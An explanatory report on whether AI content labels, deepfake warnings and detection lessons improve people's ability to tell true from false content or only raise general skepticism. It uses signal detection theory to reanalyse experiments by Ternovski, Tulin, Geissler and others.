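# AI content labels: better discernment or blanket skepticism

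## How to measure whether people judge better or only doubt more

AI content labels tell people that an image, video, audio clip or text was made or altered with artificial intelligence. Governments and platforms began to require them as generative AI, software that produces realistic media from a short written instruction, became cheap and widely available. The labels are part of a larger effort against deception that includes public warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made video, audio or images of people saying or doing things they did not. The case for this effort depends on how it affects belief. People may become better at telling true from false, or they may only become more skeptical of everything, rejecting more true content along with more false content. In a badly designed study, this blanket skepticism looks the same as better judgment.

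The measures differ in what information they give people and when. General warnings, such as news coverage, official campaigns and school lessons, inform the public that convincing fakes exist, and sometimes how to spot them, before people meet a particular fake. An AI label marks a single item as made or altered by AI, and a harm label marks one as false, misleading or manipulated. Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file that state how it was made and who edited it, following a technical standard called C2PA. Disclosure laws require companies or users to reveal the use of AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act, and a set of Chinese rules for AI providers and content-sharing platforms. It also notes that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and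 LinkedIn already require users to disclose realistic synthetic posts.

### Origin and truth

Most of these measures concern an item's origin, such as whether it was made with AI, with a camera or at a keyboard. The public usually wants to know whether the item's claim is true, which is a separate question. Both AI-generated images and genuine photographs can make true or false claims. An AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon made a false claim, but a newspaper can also use an AI-generated stock picture to illustrate an accurate report on rents. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago makes a false claim when someone reposts it with a caption dating it to yesterday, and a true one when the caption gives the correct date.

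Even an AI label with no errors leaves readers to work out whether a claim is true. It helps them judge truth only as far as the AI-made items they see are false and the rest are true, and it misleads them about the exceptions. The wording of the questions in an experiment matters for the same reason. If researchers ask "did AI make this?", a visible label supplies the answer, and scores will rise whether or not anyone understands the news better. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on videos about generative AI, avoided this by asking of each news item, "Did the depicted event ever occur?" If the event happened, a person can correctly answer yes even when the picture of it is artificial.

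### Hits, false alarms and two separate numbers

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes when making yes-or-no judgements. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that sensations vary from moment to moment because of random noise in the nervous system. A person lifting weights of 20 and 18 grams will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier. The more often this happens, the closer together the two sensations must be. In the 1950s, researchers extended the method to tasks in which people see one item at a time and answer yes or no. Judging whether a post is true is a task of this kind.

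Each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Reader believes the post | Reader does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The post is true | Hit | Miss |
| The post is false | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of true posts that readers believe. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false posts that they believe. Misses and correct rejections add no information, because a reader who believes 70% of true posts disbelieves the other 30%.

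Neither rate means much alone. Wixted gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces and, when later shown the same 25, says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. Someone with no memory at all would get the same perfect score by always saying yes, so the test must include new faces to tell the two people apart. Averaging accuracy over old and new faces is a common fix, but it is unreliable. Wixted compares a person who recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones with a person who recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, yet they have practically the same memory once the calculation allows for how freely each says yes.

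That calculation assumes that every post feels plausible to the reader to some degree. True posts feel more plausible than false ones on average, but both vary, so their plausibility forms two overlapping bell curves. The reader believes any post that feels more plausible than a certain cut-off. Ability is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and caution is the position of the cut-off.

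Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates give them away. If a reader believes 84% of true posts, the cut-off must lie one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) below the peak of the true curve, because 84% of a bell curve lies above that point. The function z performs this conversion from a proportion to a distance: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. It stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% takes a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, whereas going from 94% to 99% takes 0.77, although both are gains of five points. Two formulas then follow:

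d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discernment, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people tell true from false. A d′ of zero means they do no better than chance. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence people want before they believe, relative to the midpoint between the curves for true and false items. A positive c means people lean toward disbelief, and a negative c means they lean toward belief.

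In this report, a positive c means a leaning toward "fake", but not every researcher uses that sign. Tulin and colleagues use negative values for this leaning, so the average of −0.16 that they report for their whole sample becomes +0.16 here. The sign can reverse even when the formula stays the same. If researchers treat the fake items as the thing to detect, calling a fake item fake counts as a hit. A suspicious reader then has many hits and many false alarms, which makes c negative. Discernment stays the same either way. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose experiment on images beside true and false claims reports both d′ and c, use the same sign as this report.

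Psychologists used these tools to study memory and perception for decades before applying them to misinformation. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022) argued for them by reanalysing two published datasets in which people rated real and fake headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking sorted the headlines better (a higher d′), as the original researchers had concluded. In the pooled data they also dismissed more headlines of both kinds (a higher c). People had a higher c for headlines that went against their political side. Having seen a headline before lowered c and, in the pooled data, d′ too. Researchers need both measures because the same influence can change ability, caution or both. The two can also vary separately outside the laboratory. In *News Consumption and Misinformation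 Recognition*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) compared how people in different countries judged pro- and anti-Russia statements. They found that social media use was unrelated to discernment but associated with more balanced evaluations.

The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes as the cut-off moves. Rates of 100% are also a problem, because their z is infinite. One standard correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that type. Tulin and colleagues, who showed each person four genuine and four fake items, instead shifted such rates by 0.01. For someone who made no mistakes on those eight items, the standard correction gives a d′ of about 2.3 and the 0.01 shift gives about 4.65. Groups within one experiment can still be compared, since they all get the same correction, but d′ values from different experiments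 with few items cannot.

### A worked example

On a hypothetical platform, readers believe 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones. One group then sees a general warning that fakes are everywhere, and another takes a lesson in checking claims.

| Group | True posts believed | False posts believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After the warning | 55% | 26% | 0.77 | +0.26 |
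| After the lesson | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | +0.08 |

For the untreated group, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14. The warning leaves d′ unchanged and raises c, the cut-off for believing a post, by 0.40. This is pure blanket skepticism, because readers tell true from false no better than before, and their belief has dropped by about as much for true posts as for false ones.

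The lesson raises d′ by more than half. It also raises c a little, even though belief in true posts has not fallen. Had readers gained the same ability and kept their old cut-off, they would now believe about 77% of true posts and 32% of false ones. Instead, they believe as many true posts as before and fewer false ones. Real interventions will often change both ability and cut-off, so it makes sense to read d′ and c together, alongside the raw rates.

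Now suppose a researcher tests only false posts. Belief falls from 40% to 26% in the warned group and from 40% to 25% in the taught group, so the warning and the teaching seem to work about equally well. The data could not show that the warning also lowered belief in true posts by 15 points. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a real experiment with a similar gap, which tested short YouTube videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. Viewers were better than others at naming the technique in a manipulative statement, but the researchers included no statements without manipulation, so viewers might have begun to see manipulation everywhere.

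In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng say that every test should include true items as well as false ones, and that some items should fit the participants' existing beliefs while others clash with them. In their view, an intervention need not raise d′, the measure of how well people tell true from false, but it should never lower it. Some people accept falsehoods because they accept nearly everything, and for them the right remedy is a higher cut-off for accepting an item as true. Others accept falsehoods that flatter their own side. The three also warn against mistaking reluctance for accuracy. Americans set a much higher cut-off when deciding which political items to share than when judging whether the items were true, yet their sharing did not distinguish true from false at all.

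### Why the difference score misleads

Many experiments do include true items, but summarise the result with a difference score, which is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. The score needs no theory of curves and cut-offs, but it cancels out general suspicion only when belief in true and false items falls by the same amount. The score barely changes in the invented example, from 30 points before the warning to 29 after, because the warning happened to move the cut-off from a little below the midpoint to a little above it.

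If readers' ability to tell true posts from false ones (d′) stays at 1 and only their cut-off for believing a post (c) moves, the difference score still changes. At c = −1, readers believe 93% of true posts and 69% of false ones, a difference of 24 points. At c = 0, they believe 69% and 31%, a difference of 38, so a researcher who relied on the difference score would report a 14-point gain in discernment although ability had not changed. At c = +1, they believe 31% and 7%, and the difference is 24 again. A warning that only raises the cut-off will therefore seem to improve discernment among trusting readers and reduce it among wary ones.

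Difference scores also don't show whether people's mistakes are mostly about true news or false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, imagine one study in which people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another in which they accept 80% and 50%. The score is 30 points in both, but people do no better than chance on true news in the first study and on false news in the second.

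Rating scales add another problem, because people use them differently. Higham gives the example of his own marking when he moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. When he noticed that his marks were too high, he went through the essays again and brought the average down toward 62%. His opinion of the essays was the same, but he now demanded higher quality for each mark. Readers who rate headlines from 1 to 7 can also become stricter in this way after a warning. Higham and colleagues work through three imaginary groups that are equally good at telling headlines apart (d′ is always 1). The difference score is 0.997 when readers spread their ratings over the whole scale, 1.184 when they demand more before giving any rating, and 2.180 when they mostly pick 1s and 7s, which is more than double the first group's score.

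Their remedy is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, which treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off. With ratings from 1 to 7, the strictest cut-off counts only a 7 as belief and gives one pair of false-alarm and hit rates. Counting both 6 and 7 gives a second pair, and so on down the scale. In the group that uses the whole scale, the pairs run from 0.1% and 2.3%, through 16% and 50%, to 50% and 84%, and end at 100% and 100%. Plotted with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side, they form a curve that bows away from the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and people are guessing. More caution moves the points down along the same curve, while better judgement makes the curve bow further. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, and can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher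 rating than a randomly chosen false one. Across the three imaginary groups, AUC varied by 0.019, while the difference score varied by 1.183. The ROC curve is a fuller test than a single d′ and can also show whether the two underlying distributions are equally wide, as d′ assumes, but it requires graded answers and enough items.

Higham and colleagues applied the test to data from an experiment on *Bad News*, an online game in which people play at spreading fake news, on the theory that a small dose of manipulation "inoculates" them against more. Players rated nine posts before and after the game. Ratings fell for both true and false posts, but fell more for the false ones, which the original researchers took as better discernment. On reanalysis, AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after, a difference well within chance, while a separate measure of caution rose clearly. On these data, the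 game made players harder to convince but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

The *Bad News* result was part of a wider dispute. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already made the same criticism of inoculation studies in general. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) responded in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* by reanalyzing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias. Their body of evidence is much larger, but an outside check would be useful because one of them, Sander van der Linden, also worked on the original *Bad News* experiments. Both sides agree that signal detection theory is the way to settle the dispute. Other interventions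 have had less scrutiny of this kind. At the time of their June 2025 talk, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay were still collecting raw data on fact-check labels, literacy lessons and similar interventions, and thought it unclear whether these help people discriminate or only make them more skeptical.

### When most of what people see is true

Signal detection theory can show that an intervention has only made people more suspicious. Whether that does more harm than good depends on how much of what they read is false.

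In the example of the invented warning, readers see 1,000 posts, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. Before the warning, they believe 630 of the true posts and 40 of the false ones. Afterwards, they believe 495 of the true posts and 26 of the false ones. The warning prevents 14 false beliefs but also stops readers from believing 135 true posts, nearly ten for each false belief prevented. With the same 1,000 posts, the lesson prevents 15 false beliefs without reducing the number of true posts readers believe.

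If 600 of the 1,000 posts were false, the same warning would prevent 84 false beliefs and 60 true ones. For this particular shift, the break-even point is when about 52% of posts are false, a higher share than most people ordinarily see in their news. Pfänder and Altay argue that because people consume far more true news than false, doubting true news may make their beliefs less accurate than accepting false news would. Tulin and colleagues reason the same way, but allow that more skepticism may be desirable in a crisis, when uncertainty is high and false news is plentiful.

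A count of correct beliefs ignores how much harm each error does. A reader who believed all 1,000 posts in the example would be right 900 times, against 690 for the untreated readers, but nobody would recommend believing everything. A forged phone call that empties a bank account does more harm than a missed headline about a council budget. With 900 true posts and 100 false ones, the warning benefits readers overall if believing a false post does, on average, about ten times as much harm as no longer believing a true one. That may be so for fraud. It is much harder to argue for ordinary news, where the public also loses something by dismissing accurate reports.

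Experiments rarely reproduce the mix of true and false posts in a real feed. Many use equal numbers of each, as in the study by Tulin and colleagues, while the *Bad News* experiment used seven false posts and two true ones. With that mix, the invented warning would raise the average number of right answers from 5.6 to about 6.3 out of nine, so greater suspicion would look like better judgment. The proportions do not directly distort d′ and c, which are calculated from the rates within each kind of post, but people who see many fakes in a test may well become more cautious as they go.

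### Where readers start

The effect of any intervention also depends on how trusting people were beforehand. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news, using only groups that had received no intervention. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap, and 298 of 303 results ran in that direction. Pfänder and Altay also measured skepticism bias, which is how far ratings of true news fell short of full belief minus how far ratings of false news stood above complete disbelief. The bias was 0.32 standard deviations, meaning people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news.

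There was no evidence of excess skepticism toward headlines that suited a person's politics, but the bias toward skepticism was 0.78 higher for headlines that did not. Discernment was about the same for both. The bias was also larger when headlines appeared with a picture and an introductory line, as they do on social media, than when they appeared alone.

The meta-analysis relies largely on average ratings, which Higham and colleagues distrust, since many papers published nothing more detailed. Where Pfänder and Altay had the individual answers, they recalculated with d′ and c and reached the same main findings. The choice of headlines is a more serious problem. Nearly all the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and claims that have reached a fact-checker may be easier to doubt than falsehoods in general. Three papers, with 10,170 participants,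 all in the United States, instead collected headlines from news outlets in real time. Their participants showed lower discernment and tended to believe too much rather than doubt too much.

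## General warnings and lessons about deepfakes

How trusting people are depends partly on what they have already heard about fakes, much of it from general warnings in the news. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) searched the five most popular American news sites in March 2021 and found about 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk".

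### A warning above a political video

Ternovski and his co-authors ran two online survey experiments with American participants in 2020 to test how such messages affect belief in real footage. For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted a law requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. They also filmed him giving a bland stump speech, trained a face-swapping model on that footage, and laid the artificial face over his real one in the essential-oils speech. This gave them a genuine clip and a deepfake with the same man, words and setting.

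Each of 1,396 participants watched one of the two clips. Half saw a warning above it that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning gave no information about the clip and no advice on recognising a fake. Participants later rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video. The warning raised this suspicion by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine clip. A useful warning would have raised suspicion more for the deepfake, although the difference between the two increases is within chance. Viewers who saw no warning could not tell the two versions apart either.

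Nobody had prior knowledge of this invented politician, so the second experiment used a real one. In a televised debate in 2002, Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The clip is authentic, but the position is unusual for a Republican, so a viewer might reasonably suspect a fake. Ternovski and colleagues showed it to 1,925 people who knew Romney's party, and gave half of them the same warning. For ethical reasons, they did not make a deepfake of him. The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points and the share of viewers who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%.

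The warning also affected what people believed about Romney. Warned participants who had just watched him support women's access to abortion were 14.1 percentage points less likely than unwarned participants to answer "true" when asked whether he had ever done so. The gap was smaller, at 3.1 points, when participants had to name three facts about him in their own words, since few people mentioned abortion.

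The second experiment had no fake clip, so it cannot yield a d′. The first can show only whether groups of viewers differed, because each person saw one clip. Together, though, their results fit a simple increase in caution. If we count everyone who did not call a clip a deepfake as believing it, belief in the genuine Romney clip fell from 75.8% to 65.4%, and belief in the deepfake of the actor fell from 75.8% to 64.6%. These are drops of 0.30 and 0.33 on the z scale, so c rose while d′ barely changed. The comparison is rough because the clips and samples differed.

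These results may not show the effect of news coverage, because a warning printed directly above a video looks like a comment on that video. Some participants may have concluded that the researchers put it there because the clip was fake. In ordinary life, days or weeks may pass between a news item on deepfakes and a politician's speech, and Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect fades. They point out that people also see more such warnings in ordinary life than in the experiment. They limit their conclusion to alarmist messages and leave open whether other ways of informing people would do better.

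### One deepfake among five clips

A more specific warning tells people that something they are about to see is fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of warning on about 1,080 people in Britain, using a well-known deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. All participants first watched a minute of a real interview with Cruise so that they knew how he looks and talks.

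One group then watched five genuine clips of Cruise, and a second group watched four of those clips and the deepfake. Neither group was warned. When asked, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake made no difference. A third group watched the same clips as the second, but was told beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of this group flagged the deepfake alone. The other 78.4% flagged at least one genuine clip, including the 45% who flagged more than one clip.

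The 21.6% success rate is better than it sounds, because participants had to judge all five clips correctly. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judges each clip with 65% accuracy would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 21.6% success rate corresponds to about 74% accuracy per clip, although knowing that at least one clip was fake gave participants some help. Among people who flagged just one clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants had some ability to spot the deepfake, but far too little to identify it reliably without also flagging real footage.

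Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have increased skepticism toward all the videos. Their design cannot settle this because the unwarned groups answered a different question, so it is unknown how many genuine clips people would have called deepfakes if asked without the warning. The words "at least one" also encourage people to flag several. The two unwarned groups provide better evidence. People who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but not significantly better at noticing an actual deepfake.

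### Detection without help in 2025 and 2026

The deepfakes in both experiments were face swaps that predate the current video generators, which can produce a whole scene from a written description. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on clips from three such systems, OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half AI-made and half filmed, and judged the origin of each. They were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias toward either answer (c was −0.02 with the sign reversed). Participants knew that some clips were artificial, so they were more on guard than someone scrolling through a feed.

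In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people averaged 60% accuracy at telling real clips from AI-generated ones. They recognised 79% of AI clips made from a still picture but only 43% of those made from text. They also mistook 36% of the real footage for AI, most often when it showed natural environments. Both experiments measured how well people judged where material came from, not whether it was true.

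People also misjudge their own skill. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, but overestimated their rank relative to others by 12.8 percentile points. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on every measure. A lesson that raises people's confidence but not their skill could make this worse, since people who were too certain of their judgements were also more willing to share the clips.

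### Explainer videos on ChatGPT and Midjourney

Tulin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a general warning, because they separated it from the items people later judged, included equal numbers of true and false news items, and calculated d′ and c. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes images, can produce political disinformation, such as an article and a photorealistic picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a video of similar length on using the same tools for art, with a poem about a car made of potatoes and a matching picture. A control group saw no video. Neither video gave advice on recognising AI-made content.

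Everyone then judged eight news items, each a headline with an image. The false ones were AI-generated. The results below use the reversed sign of c, as before.

| Group | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Art video | about 0.2 | +0.19 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | +0.22 |

The published d′ for the art group is 0.52, which must be a misprint because it lies outside its confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38. The whole-sample average of 0.15 implies a value of about 0.2.

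The disinformation video left d′ practically unchanged and tripled c from a small base. In the analysis of individual answers, its viewers had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group, a difference of just under four percentage points. The increase was about the same for genuine and false news. Many of these viewers wrote that the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but its viewers also did not differ significantly from those who saw the disinformation video. Tulin and colleagues had predicted that even a harmless demonstration might raise suspicion, and their data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

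The evidence that the warning increased suspicion is weaker than it first appears. When Tulin and colleagues compared c across the three groups, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The significant result comes from a regression that treated some 7,200 answers as independent, although each participant gave eight, which tends to make p-values too small. The evidence on ability also has limits. The confidence intervals are compatible with a true gain or loss in d′ of about 0.2, and participants could hardly tell genuine items from false ones to begin with, partly because the researchers had excluded items that were too obvious in a pilot test. These results suggest that a two-minute warning produced no visible gain in ability and probably a small rise in general suspicion, far smaller than the one Ternovski and colleagues found with a warning attached to the clip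 itself.

People who had not known about generative AI before the experiment had 33% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had, again for genuine and false news alike. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who had heard of deepfakes were more suspicious. Knowing about generative AI and knowing about deepfakes may affect suspicion differently, but neither study was designed to test this.

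### Lessons in what to look for

Defenders of media literacy can reply that these experiments warned people about deepfakes without teaching them anything useful, such as how to recognise one. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images with no lesson, using 1,112 American participants.

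The text lesson listed five kinds of error common in AI-generated images: distorted anatomy, a look that is too perfect, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as wrong shadows, and scenes that are socially or historically implausible. The visual lesson added an example image to each description. The game used the same images and descriptions, but players earned points by clicking on the error under time pressure. In the feedback lesson, people judged ten images and learned after each whether they were right. The knowledge lesson explained in one paragraph how image generators work. Participants then judged five real photographs and ten AI-generated images. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 561 new participants and a plan registered in advance.

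They reported accuracy separately for genuine and fake images, which is enough to estimate d′ and c. In the table, "accepted" means judged to be a real photograph. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Lesson | Genuine / fake accepted, first study | d′ | c | Genuine / fake accepted, repeat | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% / 39% | 1.28 | −0.35 | 83% / 32% | 1.45 | −0.24 |
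| Text | 83% / 31% | 1.44 | −0.23 | 78% / 20% | 1.59 | +0.04 |
| Visual | 80% / 26% | 1.49 | −0.09 | 83% / 19% | 1.84 | −0.04 |
| Game | 81% / 34% | 1.30 | −0.24 | 75% / 22% | 1.43 | +0.05 |
| Feedback | 84% / 40% | 1.26 | −0.38 | 85% / 31% | 1.54 | −0.27 |
| Knowledge | 84% / 36% | 1.37 | −0.31 | 80% / 28% | 1.43 | −0.14 |

The visual lesson worked best. It raised people's ability to tell fakes from genuine images (d′) by 0.21 in the first study and 0.39 in the repeat, and their caution (c) by 0.26 and 0.20. The text lesson raised d′ by less, about 0.15 in both studies, and in the repeat most of its effect was extra caution. The game made people more cautious in both studies but didn't improve their ability in either. Geissler and colleagues counted it among the lessons that improved the detection of fakes in the repeat, where it raised detection by nine percentage points. But it also cut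 the acceptance of genuine photographs by more than eight points, as they acknowledge. On a feed with 900 genuine images and 100 fakes, players would catch about 9 more fakes and reject about 76 more genuine pictures.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons do not generally make people more skeptical of real images, but their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. They ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a loss or gain larger than a chosen margin, here five percentage points. In the first study, the tests were inconclusive for all the lessons, meaning the data could exclude neither zero harm nor a harm of more than five points. Each person saw only five genuine photographs, so a conclusive result was never likely. For the visual lesson, the estimated loss on genuine photographs was four points in the first study and almost nothing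 in the repeat.

The benefits also faded. Two weeks later, no lesson in the first study had a significant effect. In the repeat study, people who had taken the visual lesson still caught more fakes than the control group (77.5% against 68.9%). But they also accepted fewer genuine photographs, so their gain in d′ had fallen from 0.39 to about 0.16.

This kind of teaching can also help professionals. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session on five categories of visible error, using 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The real images had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw alone does not prove an image is AI-generated. Training raised d′ by 0.36. It also moved c by 0.12 toward "fake", but that shift could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that good clues can improve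 ability without adding much suspicion. Including a few real images may have helped. Geissler and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which training on synthetic faces made people call more faces synthetic, probably because the training included no real ones.

Researchers have also tried inoculation against deepfakes. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) gave participants a text about political deepfakes, an interactive game or neither, and then showed them a deepfake of a politician. Zhang reports in an article for general readers, *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, that both the text and the game improved people's ability to spot such fakes. The design does not support that conclusion. It tested the three groups with two kinds of deepfake but no matching genuine clip, so the effect on belief in real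 videos is unknown. The protection also had limits, since Zhang and colleagues found that deepfakes that clashed with people's political attitudes led to greater agreement with their false message.

### Why a warning changes caution and a clue can change ability

Signal detection theory explains why warnings and lessons have such different effects. A warning that deepfakes exist applies equally to every clip, so it cannot make fakes easier to tell from real footage. It can only change how many fakes viewers expect, and therefore how genuine a clip must look before they accept it (the criterion, c).

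The size of the change follows from the theory. For a viewer who wants as many right answers as possible, the best cut-off is

c = ln(expected share of fakes ÷ expected share of genuine clips) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. A viewer with the average ability that Xue and colleagues measured, a d′ of 0.66, who expects half of all clips to be fake should set c at 0. That viewer will accept 63% of genuine clips and 37% of fakes. If the viewer expects only one clip in ten to be fake, the best c is about −3.3, which means accepting practically everything, because the viewer's eye is too weak to justify overruling such good odds. Suppose that one clip in ten really is fake, and that a frightening news report persuades this viewer that half of them are. The viewer's answers will then go from about 900 right out of 1,000 to about 630, with no change in eyesight or intelligence.

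Lewis and colleagues make a similar point with a formula for the chance that a clip is fake when a viewer thinks it is. If viewers correctly identify 62.5% of both fake and genuine clips, and one clip in ten is fake, that chance is only 16%. More than four out of five clips that viewers call fake would be real, which helps anyone who wants to disown a genuine recording. If viewers do no better than chance, the formula's result is just the share of clips that are fake, so their judgment adds no information.

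A clue helps only if it appears more often in fakes than in genuine items. Suppose viewers accept 70% of photographs and 40% of AI-generated images, which gives a d′ of 0.78. They then learn to reject any picture with malformed hands, a flaw visible in 30% of the fakes and, because of odd angles or blur, in 1% of the photographs. If the flaw is equally common in the pictures they would otherwise have accepted and rejected, they will now accept 69% of photographs and 28% of fakes. Their d′ rises to 1.09, and they reject very few additional photographs.

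Some popular advice fails this test. A face that looks too perfect may be a sign of AI, but professional photographers and retouchers also aim for that look. An unlikely scene is an even worse clue in the news, which reports unlikely events every day. Romney's promise was worth knowing about because it was unlikely for a Republican. Advice to distrust the improbable lowers belief in many fakes, but also in the true stories that people most need to believe. An explanation of how generators work contains no clues at all, so the knowledge lesson had little effect on d′.

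### Why clues expire

Companies remove visible errors as they improve their image and video generators. In the invented example, suppose that a new generator draws hands badly in only 3% of its images. The viewers' d′ drops back to 0.79, almost where it started. It could drop further if they have come to treat normal hands as proof that a picture is real.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this decline. They showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The fakes came from three collections. Two already existed, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, and rely largely on swapped or animated faces. The third, their own DF26, consists of entire scenes made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Every session mixed fakes from all three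 collections with matching genuine clips. These approximate values come from their accuracy figures.

| Collection | Genuine accepted | Fake accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 25.5% | 1.35 | −0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 30.2% | 1.13 | −0.04 |
| DF26 | 76.0% | 47.4% | 0.77 | −0.32 |

Viewers accepted genuine clips at about the same rate in all three collections but accepted far more of the newer fakes. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it changes when either curve moves. It was negative for DF26 because the fakes had moved closer to the real footage while the viewers' cut-off stayed where it was. The negative value does not mean that viewers relaxed their standards, since they saw the clips in random order and did not know which collection each came from. The collections differ in technique as well as age, so the comparison does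 not isolate progress over time.

The results also varied by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 47.5% of those from Veo 3.1, but only 25.2% of those LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real video. They also wrongly called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they had almost no ability to tell the LTX 2.3 clips from real ones. Software detected the same clips comparatively easily, which means they contain traces that people can't see. Teaching viewers to spot fakes by eye could not have helped with these clips.

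Differences between generators make general advice hard to write. The training described in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) needed separate material for each image model. Faces from StyleGAN3, an older type of generator, often had abnormal skin texture that people could recognise only under magnification, whereas images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 tended to look too polished overall. People on social media do not know which model made a picture, so they cannot tell which lesson to apply. Geissler and colleagues argue that short lessons are at least easy to update when new errors appear. That is true as long as the new errors are visible. Each update must also reach people who learned the old lesson, and their gains had mostly faded within two weeks.

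Other clues do not depend on the image generator. Ternovski and colleagues suggest training people to look at context, such as the source of a video. The inoculation games and videos that Simchon and colleagues reanalysed teach people to recognise manipulative content. Viewers can also use a reverse image search to find earlier copies of a picture online. Geissler and colleagues note that this can work, but that it takes time and effort and must be repeated for every picture people doubt.

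## AI labels on headlines and written messages

Platforms can label AI-generated content when people can no longer recognize it themselves. Text is an obvious candidate because it lacks visual clues, such as the malformed hands in some AI-generated images.

### The same headlines with and without the label

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on the label with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Altay and Gilardi varied whether headlines were true separately from whether a human or AI wrote them. For the first experiment, in 2023, they took eight true stories from mainstream American outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites, and had ChatGPT write a second version of each headline from the full article. Nearly 2,000 Americans saw all 16 stories as Facebook-style posts with a picture and no named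 outlet. Half of the headlines each person saw were written by humans and half by AI. Some participants rated how accurate each claim was, from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and the others rated how likely they were to share it.

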